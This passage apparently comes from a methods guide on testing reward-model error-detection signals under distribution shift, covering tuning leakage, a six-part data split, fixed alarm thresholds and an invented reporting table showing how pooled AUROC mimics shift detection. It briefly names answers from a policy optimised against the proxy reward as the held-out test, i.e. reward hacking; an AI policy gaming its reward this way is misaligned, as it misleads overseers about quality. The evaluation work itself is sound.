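Testing on fresh cases from the same distribution removes that luck but leaves a more serious leak. Suppose a signal adds response length to ensemble disagreement, with the weight on length chosen on legal questions, where the proxy overrates long answers. The chosen weight will be large, and the signal will also do well on new legal questions because the proxy has the same fault there. On recipes, where the proxy might underrate long answers, the signal could do worse than chance. Although the proxy was never trained on legal questions, the signal was fitted to the proxy's errors on them, so new legal questions no longer test the signal under an unseen shift.

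Some choices amount to tuning even though they don't look like it. A tester who sees that a signal performs best when errors are defined as gaps above one point, and then adopts that cut-off, has fitted the definition of error to the signal. A tester who chooses a penalty weight by the final gold score on one set of prompts has used information that a developer won't have in deployment.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, noted the problem for image classifiers. The outliers used to prepare a detector may differ from those it meets in use, and tests with only two datasets can give optimistic results. They proposed a scheme with three. For reward models, a similar split could look like this:

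| Part | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Comparisons on ordinary topics | Train the proxy and the ensemble |
| Familiar validation | New prompts on the same topics | Choose learning rates and put scores on one scale |
| Tuning shift | Legal questions | Choose the signal's settings, penalty weights, the direction of each baseline and the alarm threshold |
| Familiar test | More new prompts on the same topics | Report |
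| Known-shift test | New legal questions | Report |
| Final shift | Answers from a policy optimised against the proxy | Open once, then report |

The tester fixes the error cut-offs before computing any uncertainties, and keeps all responses to the same prompt in the same part of the data split. The final test should use a different kind of distribution shift from the one used for tuning. If the tester tunes on law and holds out medicine, the final test shows whether the signal works on another professional subject, but gives little evidence about optimised answers or another language. The final test also needs enough errors, preferably 200 or more.

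If a signal beats its baselines on new legal questions but not on the final shift, it probably depends on the tester knowing the shift in advance. Comparing the signal's raw AUROCs on the two shifts is less informative, because errors may be harder to detect on one than on the other. If the tester changes the signal after seeing the final result, the next test needs a new shift. With few datasets, the tester can tune on all kinds of shift but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each kind, as long as nobody redesigns the method after looking at the results.

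*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that benchmarks often set a separate alarm threshold for each shifted dataset, while a deployed detector needs a single one. Precision on the final shift should therefore be calculated at the threshold chosen earlier, even if that threshold flags far more or fewer cases than intended.

### A reporting form

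The form below has fields for everything a reader needs to distinguish error detection from shift detection. Following Miller's suggestion, it gives the number of prompts next to the number of pairs. The entries are invented.

| Set-up | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | Standard deviation of the scores of five reward models |
| Error | The proxy ranks a pair in the wrong order and the gold margin is at least one point (410 closer pairs left out) |
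| Tuned on | Familiar validation prompts and legal questions |
| Kept back | Answers from a policy optimised against the proxy |
| Intervals | 95%, from 2,000 resamples of whole prompts |
| Training seeds | Five complete ensembles, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.53 on the final shift |
| Gold models | Two, with every reward model retrained, giving 0.49 and 0.51 on the final shift |
| Alarm threshold | Chosen on the tuning data to flag 25% of pairs |

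| Result | Familiar topics | New legal questions | Optimised answers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (prompts) | 1,000 (250) | 500 (125) | 500 (125) | 2,000 (500) |
| Errors | 60 (6%) | 200 (40%) | 240 (48%) | 500 (25%) |
| Errors that all five members make | 35 | 130 | 170 | 335 |
| Signal's AUROC | 0.53 (0.44–0.62) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 0.49 (0.43–0.55) | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) |
| Margin's AUROC | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
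| AUROC of a familiar-or-shifted label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Signal minus margin | −0.13 (−0.24 to −0.02) | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.11 (−0.18 to −0.04) | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Pairs flagged | 6 | 256 | 247 | 509 |
| Flags that are errors | 1 of 6 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

Within every group, the signal's AUROC interval includes 0.5 and the margin does better. A paper that printed only the last column, without the row for the familiar-or-shifted label, could still report an AUROC of 0.74, a clear lead over the margin, and flags that are right 44% of the time when only 25% of pairs are errors. Flags placed at random among the legal and optimised pairs would also be right 44% of the time.
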